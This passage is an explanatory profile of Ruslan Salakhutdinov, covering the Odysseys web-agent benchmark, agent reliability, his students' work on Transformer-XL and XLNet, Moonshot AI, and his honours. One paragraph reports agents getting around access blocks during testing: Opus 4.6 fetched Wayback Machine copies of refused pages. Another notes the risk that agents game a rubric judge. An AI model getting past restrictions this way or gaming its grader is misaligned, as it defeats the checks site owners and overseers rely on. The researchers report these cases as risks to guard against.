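Bloomberg reported on 22 April 2026 that Sooth was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million, including the new money. Felicis was to lead the round, and the other backers included Yann LeCun, who had left Meta by then, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was advising the company.

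Senkut and Haskaraman also make a technical claim, which is that Sooth uses a time series model, one that learns from measurements over time, because large language models are "structurally unfit" for precise forecasting. Language models learn to predict the next word, they argue, when a forecaster should optimise a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. One example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of

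0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.21

while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.25.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Language models are usually trained with log loss, which is itself a proper scoring rule, although it scores predictions of words rather than events. Developers can also train a language model further on questions whose answers have since become known. So whether Sooth's model forecasts better has to be tested. Senkut and Haskaraman report only that a prototype came close to the accuracy of prediction markets, where people bet on events. They give no figures, and their firm has a financial interest in the company.

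### Odysseys

At Carnegie Mellon, meanwhile, the short tasks of 2024 were becoming too easy for the best agents. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that appeared in April of that year, has 200 long-horizon tasks on the live internet. These take many steps, and often hours of work, before anyone can judge success. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, places to stay and local food. Lawrence Jang and Koh were joint first authors, and Salakhutdinov was the last of four.

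The tasks came partly from real browsing. The researchers recruited 248 people in the US and Britain, who labelled stretches of their own Chrome history with what they had been trying to do. This produced 2,380 short "journeys", of which 696 were good enough to keep. GPT-5.4 combined related journeys into longer tasks, and the researchers inspected each one. Only 90 of the 200 tasks were made this way. The researchers wrote another 30 from their own needs, and GPT-5.4 generated the other 80 from examples, which people then reviewed. Since the generated tasks were all meant to be hard, they make up most of the 109 tasks in the hardest group. Scores on that group are therefore a weaker measure of everyday browsing than the benchmark's origins suggest.

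Jang and colleagues graded the tasks with rubrics because nobody could write an automatic check for every one of them on websites that keep changing. A rubric is a list of requirements that are checked separately, so an agent can get partial credit. In one task, a user asks for a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York knee surgeons, with each surgeon's official profile open in its own tab and a summary of the hospitals that appear most often. A rubric can check the number of surgeons, the open tabs and the summary separately. The 200 tasks have 1,225 rubric items in total, about six each. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the items one at a time using all of an agent's screenshots and actions.

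To test this judge, people marked the same items for 120 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On whether a run had met every requirement, the rubric method matched their marking 92.6% of the time. An older method, in which a language model gives one verdict on the whole run, matched it 75.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, which was about one half here. For rubrics this gives (0.926 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.849, and for the single verdict it gives 0.508. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. The older method's main fault was severity, as it failed about 30% of the runs that people had passed. The comparison does favour rubrics somewhat, because the people were also marking rubric items and not giving a general opinion of each run.

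Each agent had at most 100 steps per task. The first four columns of figures in the table give the percentage of tasks on which an agent met every requirement, and the last column gives the average share of requirements it met.

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All 200 | Average share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 | 55.4 |
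| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 31.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 31.1 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.2 | 19.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 38.4 |

Opus 4.6 completed 89 of the 200 tasks in full, but only 12 of the 109 hard ones. Small differences on the hard tasks mean little. For example, Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model with public weights, completed five of them and GPT-5.4 completed four.

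The two leading models failed in different ways. Opus 4.6 tended to keep researching without starting the document it was supposed to produce, and it reached the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a long, correct plan and then stopped after a few steps. Both scored zero on the tasks with 10 to 30 places to visit, such as the stadium trip, because they got stuck on the first stage. Jang and colleagues suggest dividing such tasks among several agents. The step limit accounts for some of the failures, since Opus 4.6 completed many more tasks with a limit of 200 steps, but the same change did not help a Qwen model.

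However, a run of 100 steps with Opus 4.6 took about half an hour and cost about $2.50, so the researchers also measured efficiency. They divided the share of requirements met on each task by the number of steps, then averaged over all tasks. An agent that meets five of six requirements in 80 steps scores 0.83 / 80, or about 1.04%. GPT-5.4 had the best result, 1.15%, against 1.06% for Opus 4.6. Part of its lead came from sending about two actions per step, such as typing a query and pressing enter, while Opus 4.6 always sent one.

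### What he would trust an agent to do

In May 2026 Salakhutdinov argued that an agent learns too little from a single pass-or-fail signal when a task takes hours. In reinforcement learning, an agent typically makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever it did in the better ones. GPT-5.4 succeeded 3.7% of the time on the hard tasks in Odysseys. At that rate, the chance that eight independent attempts at a task all fail is 0.963⁸, or about 74%. When they do, they all get the same score, and the agent learns nothing from them. With a rubric, an attempt that met four of six requirements would score higher than one that met two.

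Jang and colleagues proposed using rubrics to train weaker models in this way, but left it for later work. An agent in training may find ways to satisfy the judge without doing the task. Their comparison with human marking could not measure this risk, because its 120 runs came from a model that had not been trained against the judge. Partial credit can also reward work of little use, such as an itinerary with hotels but no flights.

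Salakhutdinov also said that he would not let an agent book a flight if it was 80% reliable. Such an agent would fail to make the right booking one time in five. Even 80% reliability is hard to reach on a long task. If any mistake ruins a 100-step task, an agent needs to get each step right about 99.8% of the time to finish 80% of its tasks. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the requirement is less strict in practice, but they can't correct a payment that has already gone through.

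Agents have improved a good deal since he said this. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), published in September, gives a score of 66.3% for UI-Venus-2-27B, measured as the share of *Odysseys* tasks on which it met every requirement. Opus 4.6 had scored 44.5% on the same metric in April, which matches the report's margin of 21.8 points over the strongest rival. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the number of steps allowed. The new model still left about a third of the tasks incomplete.

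Another benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. It counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and it reports the average share of checkpoints passed as a separate score, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Claude Opus 4.8 led in July 2026, completing 20.6% of the tasks, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a collection of results by a company that makes web agents. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a later tally, lists a best result of 32.0%, from Muse Spark 1.3, but notes that its entries mix different versions of the tasks and different graders. Partial scores exceed 75%. Agents thus pass most of the checkpoints on many tasks that a pass-or-fail signal would count as total failures, which supports Salakhutdinov's point about training, though the completion rate matters more to a user who needs the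 finished result.

Agents have passed 80% success on shorter tasks. Yutori lists a success rate of 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and 97.7% for an agent called Hark on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites. But a benchmark score is an average over different tasks, so someone who wants an agent to book a flight can't tell from it how often the agent will get that task right. An agent that scores 86% might succeed every time on most tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 14% chance of failing on any of them.

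*Odysseys* doesn't answer this question either, because its tasks mostly involve searching, reading and comparing. Its designers deliberately avoided purchases and form submissions, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent can spend money safely.

Salakhutdinov wanted fixed barriers for actions that nobody can undo, because he thought training could not guarantee that an error would never happen again. Training changes how likely an action is, and even a very unlikely action will occur given enough opportunities. An agent that makes a wrong payment once in 10,000 bookings will make about 100 in a million. If the payment software blocks every charge above a set amount until the owner confirms it, the limit holds whatever the agent has learned.

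However, the barrier has to block the outcome, not just one way of reaching it. When a website refused Opus 4.6 access to a page during the *Odysseys* tests, the model sometimes fetched an old copy from the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. In 23 runs, GPT-5.4 read the underlying code of product pages that did not display properly. Both workarounds helped with the tasks, but Jang and colleagues list them among the unintended uses of a browser that developers should guard against, because an agent could use similar workarounds to get past a legitimate restriction.

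Salakhutdinov's last condition was that people should make the final decision in critical tasks. Limiting this to critical tasks makes it more practical, because a person who had to approve each of 100 steps would probably soon stop reading them. The agent could do the searching and comparing that *Odysseys* measures without approval, and a person would decide whether to make the booking.

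## Students, conference roles and honours

Much of the work Salakhutdinov has published since 2011, including the papers on dropout and VisualWebArena, has a student as first author. Many of these students had a second adviser, and some later founded AI companies.

### Students at Toronto

Salakhutdinov and Hinton jointly supervised Nitish Srivastava and Charlie Tang. Srivastava received his doctorate in 2017, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of academic advisers. The database also lists Jimmy Ba, with a 2018 doctorate, as Salakhutdinov's student, although Hinton was Ba's main supervisor. Ba is best known for developing Adam, a widely used method of adjusting a network's weights, with Diederik Kingma. He later co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

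Tang worked on images with parts missing or covered. In *Robust Boltzmann Machines for Recognition and Denoising* (2012), Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton used one restricted Boltzmann machine to model a face and another to model the shape of whatever hid it, such as sunglasses or a scarf. The program could then ignore the hidden pixels and fill in a plausible face. Tang and Srivastava both later worked at Apple.

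Elman Mansimov joined the group as an undergraduate, according to Salakhutdinov's group page. He wrote *Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs* (2015) with Srivastava and Salakhutdinov. Their system compressed a short clip into a list of numbers, from which one network rebuilt the clip and another predicted the next frames. They trained the system on both tasks because one trained only to rebuild can memorise the frames, while one trained only to predict tends to forget all but the last few. Mansimov then led the project that generated pictures from captions. He earned his doctorate at New York University and joined Amazon.

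### Students at Carnegie Mellon

Devendra Chaplot, who led work on an agent that followed written instructions in the game Doom, finished his doctorate in 2021. His *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM* (2020) described a simulated robot exploring an unfamiliar building. One network turned the camera's view into a floor plan, and a second chose a distant point to head for. An ordinary path planner worked out the route, and a third network chose the individual movements. Chaplot has since worked at Facebook, Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

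Jing Yu Koh, who worked on both VisualWebArena and *Odysseys*, began his doctorate in 2022 with Daniel Fried and Salakhutdinov as joint advisers. In 2023 the three of them found a way to let a language model handle pictures without much extra training. They left the model unchanged and trained only small layers that translated between image features and the model's representations of words.

The most prominent of the Carnegie Mellon students is Zhilin Yang, whom Salakhutdinov and William Cohen advised. Yang published 12 papers at leading conferences in two years, nine of them as first author, according to Siebel Scholars' *Zhilin Yang*. One of these papers dealt with a limit on how language models choose the next word. Such a model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers and each word in its vocabulary as another list of d numbers. It scores each word by multiplying the two lists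 together, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which also produced the attention weights in the captioning system.

For any text, the logarithms of the word probabilities are therefore a combination of at most d + 1 fixed patterns. With d at a few hundred and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is probably too few for real language. Yang and his co-authors had the model compute several softmaxes and average them. The logarithm of an average isn't restricted in this way, so the model can represent many more patterns without a larger d.

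### Transformer-XL

Yang shared first authorship of his two best-known papers, both from 2019, with Zihang Dai. Yiming Yang advised Dai's doctoral work in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, so Dai was more Salakhutdinov's co-author than his student. Dai later went to Google and, like Ba, co-founded xAI.

Both papers build on the transformer, a network that updates its representation of each token (a word or part of a word) by taking a weighted average over other tokens. Early transformer language models cut a text into fixed-length segments and processed each one separately, so the model had no earlier context at the start of a segment.

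In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) stored the model's hidden states from each segment of text for use in the next. Every layer can attend to the states that the layer below produced for the previous segment, as well as those for the current one. Training doesn't backpropagate through the stored states, which reduces the computation needed.

Information moves back one segment per layer. The top layer's state for segment 13 draws on the layer below's state for segment 12, which draws on the next layer down for segment 11, and so on. With 12 layers and segments of 512 tokens, the reach is

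12 × 512 = 6,144 tokens

compared with at most 512 for a model that starts afresh each time.

Reusing old states causes a problem with word order. Transformers usually label each token with its position in the segment, so the fifth token of the old segment and the fifth of the new one would carry the same label. Transformer-XL uses the distance between two tokens instead, which here is 512. The score that decides how much token i attends to an earlier token j is

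score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·rᵢ₋ⱼ + u·kⱼ + v·rᵢ₋ⱼ

where qᵢ describes what token i is looking for, kⱼ describes token j, and rᵢ₋ⱼ represents the distance between them. The first term matches the two tokens by content, and the second lets token i prefer certain distances. The vectors u and v are the same for every i, so the last two terms capture which words and which distances matter in general.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Transformer-XL reduced perplexity from the previous best of 20.5 to 18.3. A perplexity of 18.3 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 18.3 equally likely words. Extra context stopped helping much after about 900 words, far fewer than the model could in theory draw on.

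### XLNet

XLNet used the same stored states and relative positions to compete with BERT, Google's leading language model of the time. BERT learned by hiding about 15% of the tokens in a text and predicting them from the rest. This let it use the words on both sides of a gap, which a model that reads from left to right can't do. But it predicted each hidden word separately. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", BERT predicts "York" without using "New".

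Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, trained their model to predict words one at a time in a random order. The words keep their places in the sentence and only the order of prediction changes. For an order z, the model maximises

Σₜ log p(x_zₜ | x_z₁, …, x_zₜ₋₁)

averaged over many orders. If the order is "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", the model predicts "New" from the last three words and then "York" from all four others. In another order it might predict "New" from "York". Over many orders, each word learns from context on both sides, and the model still takes account of the words it has already predicted.

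XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The fairest comparison used models of the same size trained on the same text. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China, XLNet answered 77.4% correctly and the best of three versions of BERT 75.1%. The full version of XLNet scored higher, but it had trained on roughly ten times as much text as BERT. Within weeks, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) showed in *RoBERTa* that BERT's method could match or beat XLNet's first published scores if it was also trained on more text and for longer. Most later large language models went back to predicting words from left to right.

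### Yang and Moonshot AI

Yang finished his doctorate in 2019 and returned to China. When his company became famous in July 2026, some American commentators blamed US immigration policy for his departure. Salakhutdinov replied on X that there was "a lot of confusion and misinformation" about this (Combs, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*). He said Yang had several opportunities at US companies, including Apple, but had told him he would regret it for life if he didn't try to start his own company. Salakhutdinov added that many of his international students stay in the US, though the immigration process can be intimidating even for the best of them.

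According to Caixin Global (2026), Yang left his first company, Recurrent AI, in early 2023 to start the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which he named after Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Five investors in Recurrent AI began arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that he and a co-founder had started raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers.

Moonshot at first concentrated on increasing how much text a model can use at once, the problem Transformer-XL had addressed. Its chatbot, Kimi, could handle 200,000 Chinese characters at its launch in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later. According to Caixin Global, Moonshot cut its advertising and put its resources into a larger model after the Chinese company DeepSeek released much stronger models in early 2025. Kimi K2, with 1 trillion weights, followed in July 2025.

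Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights and a context window of a million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. In *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, O'Brien (2026) reported that K3 took first place in one ranking of coding ability and quoted Salakhutdinov calling it "a huge win for the open-source community".

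Moonshot's current flagship is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 announced on 23 October 2026. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that it is better than K3 at coding, financial research and 3D design, and that Moonshot deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

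Moonshot's valuation rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion in roughly six months of 2026. In September the company was reportedly considering listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai, partly because it needed cash (Ruberry, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*). It has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO, according to a Chinese press report cited in The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

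It is disputed how much of Kimi's ability is Moonshot's own work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of improperly training their models on Claude's output. The Chinese government calls such accusations groundless. Meanwhile, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building one of its main products on Kimi K2.5, O'Brien notes.

### Who deserves the credit?

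The attention to Yang led to an argument over how much credit his adviser, Salakhutdinov, deserved for his students' success. In July 2026 Peyman Milanfar, an imaging researcher at Google, argued that the credit belonged largely to the students, because Salakhutdinov had advised most of the successful ones while holding executive posts in industry. In reply, Salakhutdinov cited the students' independence and the environment at Carnegie Mellon.

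The dates support Milanfar for some of the students.

| Student | Time with Salakhutdinov | Overlap with an executive post |
|---|---|---|
| Tang | Toronto doctorate, finished 2015 | None |
| Mansimov | Toronto undergraduate, until 2015 | None |
| Srivastava | Toronto doctorate, finished 2017 | Only the end (Apple) |
| Yang | Carnegie Mellon doctorate, finished 2019 | All but about eight months (Apple) |
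| Chaplot | Carnegie Mellon doctorate, finished 2021 | Most of it (Apple) |
| Koh | Carnegie Mellon doctorate, begun 2022 | The later part (Meta) |

Yang's case is the clearest. His doctorate took four years, so he must have started in 2015, before Salakhutdinov arrived at Carnegie Mellon in February 2016. Apple appointed Salakhutdinov that October, and Transformer-XL and XLNet both appeared while he worked there. But the claim is wrong for the Toronto students. VisualWebArena appeared in January 2024, ten months before the first public record of the Meta job.

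The dates don't show how much time he gave each student, so they aren't enough to determine how the credit should be divided. He was an author of both 2019 papers, but so were Yiming Yang and Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon and Quoc Le of Google, which makes it hard to credit any one senior researcher with them. Salakhutdinov's answer also supports much of Milanfar's point, since students who work independently deserve most of the credit for the results.

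### Honours

Salakhutdinov received most of his awards in his first years as a professor, as a promising young researcher. The years below come from his list *Grants, Scholarships and Fellowships*, except the last, which comes from Carnegie Mellon's announcement.

| Honour | Years | What it recognises or supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | 2011–2014 | Membership of its programme on neural computation and perception |
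| Early Researcher Award | 2012–2017 | New researchers in Ontario who are building a team |
| Connaught New Researcher Award | 2012–2014 | New professors at the University of Toronto |
| Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship | 2013–2015 | Outstanding early-career scientists in the US and Canada |
| Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship | 2013–2015 | Promising new professors of computer science |
| Google Faculty Award | 2014–2015 | University research of interest to Google |
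| UPMC Professor of Computer Science | 2017 | Endowed chair at Carnegie Mellon |

Hinton had founded the CIFAR programme in 2004, when few other funders were interested in neural networks. Salakhutdinov later became a senior fellow of the institute, according to INSAIT, which also lists a Canada Research Chair in Statistical Machine Learning and Nvidia's Pioneers of AI award. Canada Research Chairs are federally funded professorships. He probably received his late in his time at Toronto, because it is missing from his own list, where the most recent entries begin in 2014.

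UPMC meant its chairs to support research that would improve healthcare. The other two chairs went to the statisticians Kathryn Roeder, who studies the genetics of autism, and Larry Wasserman. Rea and Spice described Salakhutdinov's recent work as recognising objects in images, classifying videos and understanding text, so he received the chair more for general methods than for any medical result.

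### Conference roles

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at conferences, so the people who run them have considerable influence over the field. Salakhutdinov has held two senior posts at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest. In 2019 he and Kamalika Chaudhuri were its programme chairs, who organise the reviewing and make the final decisions on papers. ICML received about 3,400 submissions that year, and Chaplot helped to run the process as one of two workflow chairs.

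The job also brought Salakhutdinov a seat on the board. A list of members published by ICML gives "2019 Program Chair" beside his name.

He returned to ICML in 2024 as general chair, responsible for the whole conference, according to ICML's *Organizers*. By then submissions had grown to about 9,500, and four programme chairs shared the work that two had done in 2019. The 2024 conference also introduced a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting new results. He is also an action editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, where he chooses reviewers for the papers assigned to him and decides whether to publish them.
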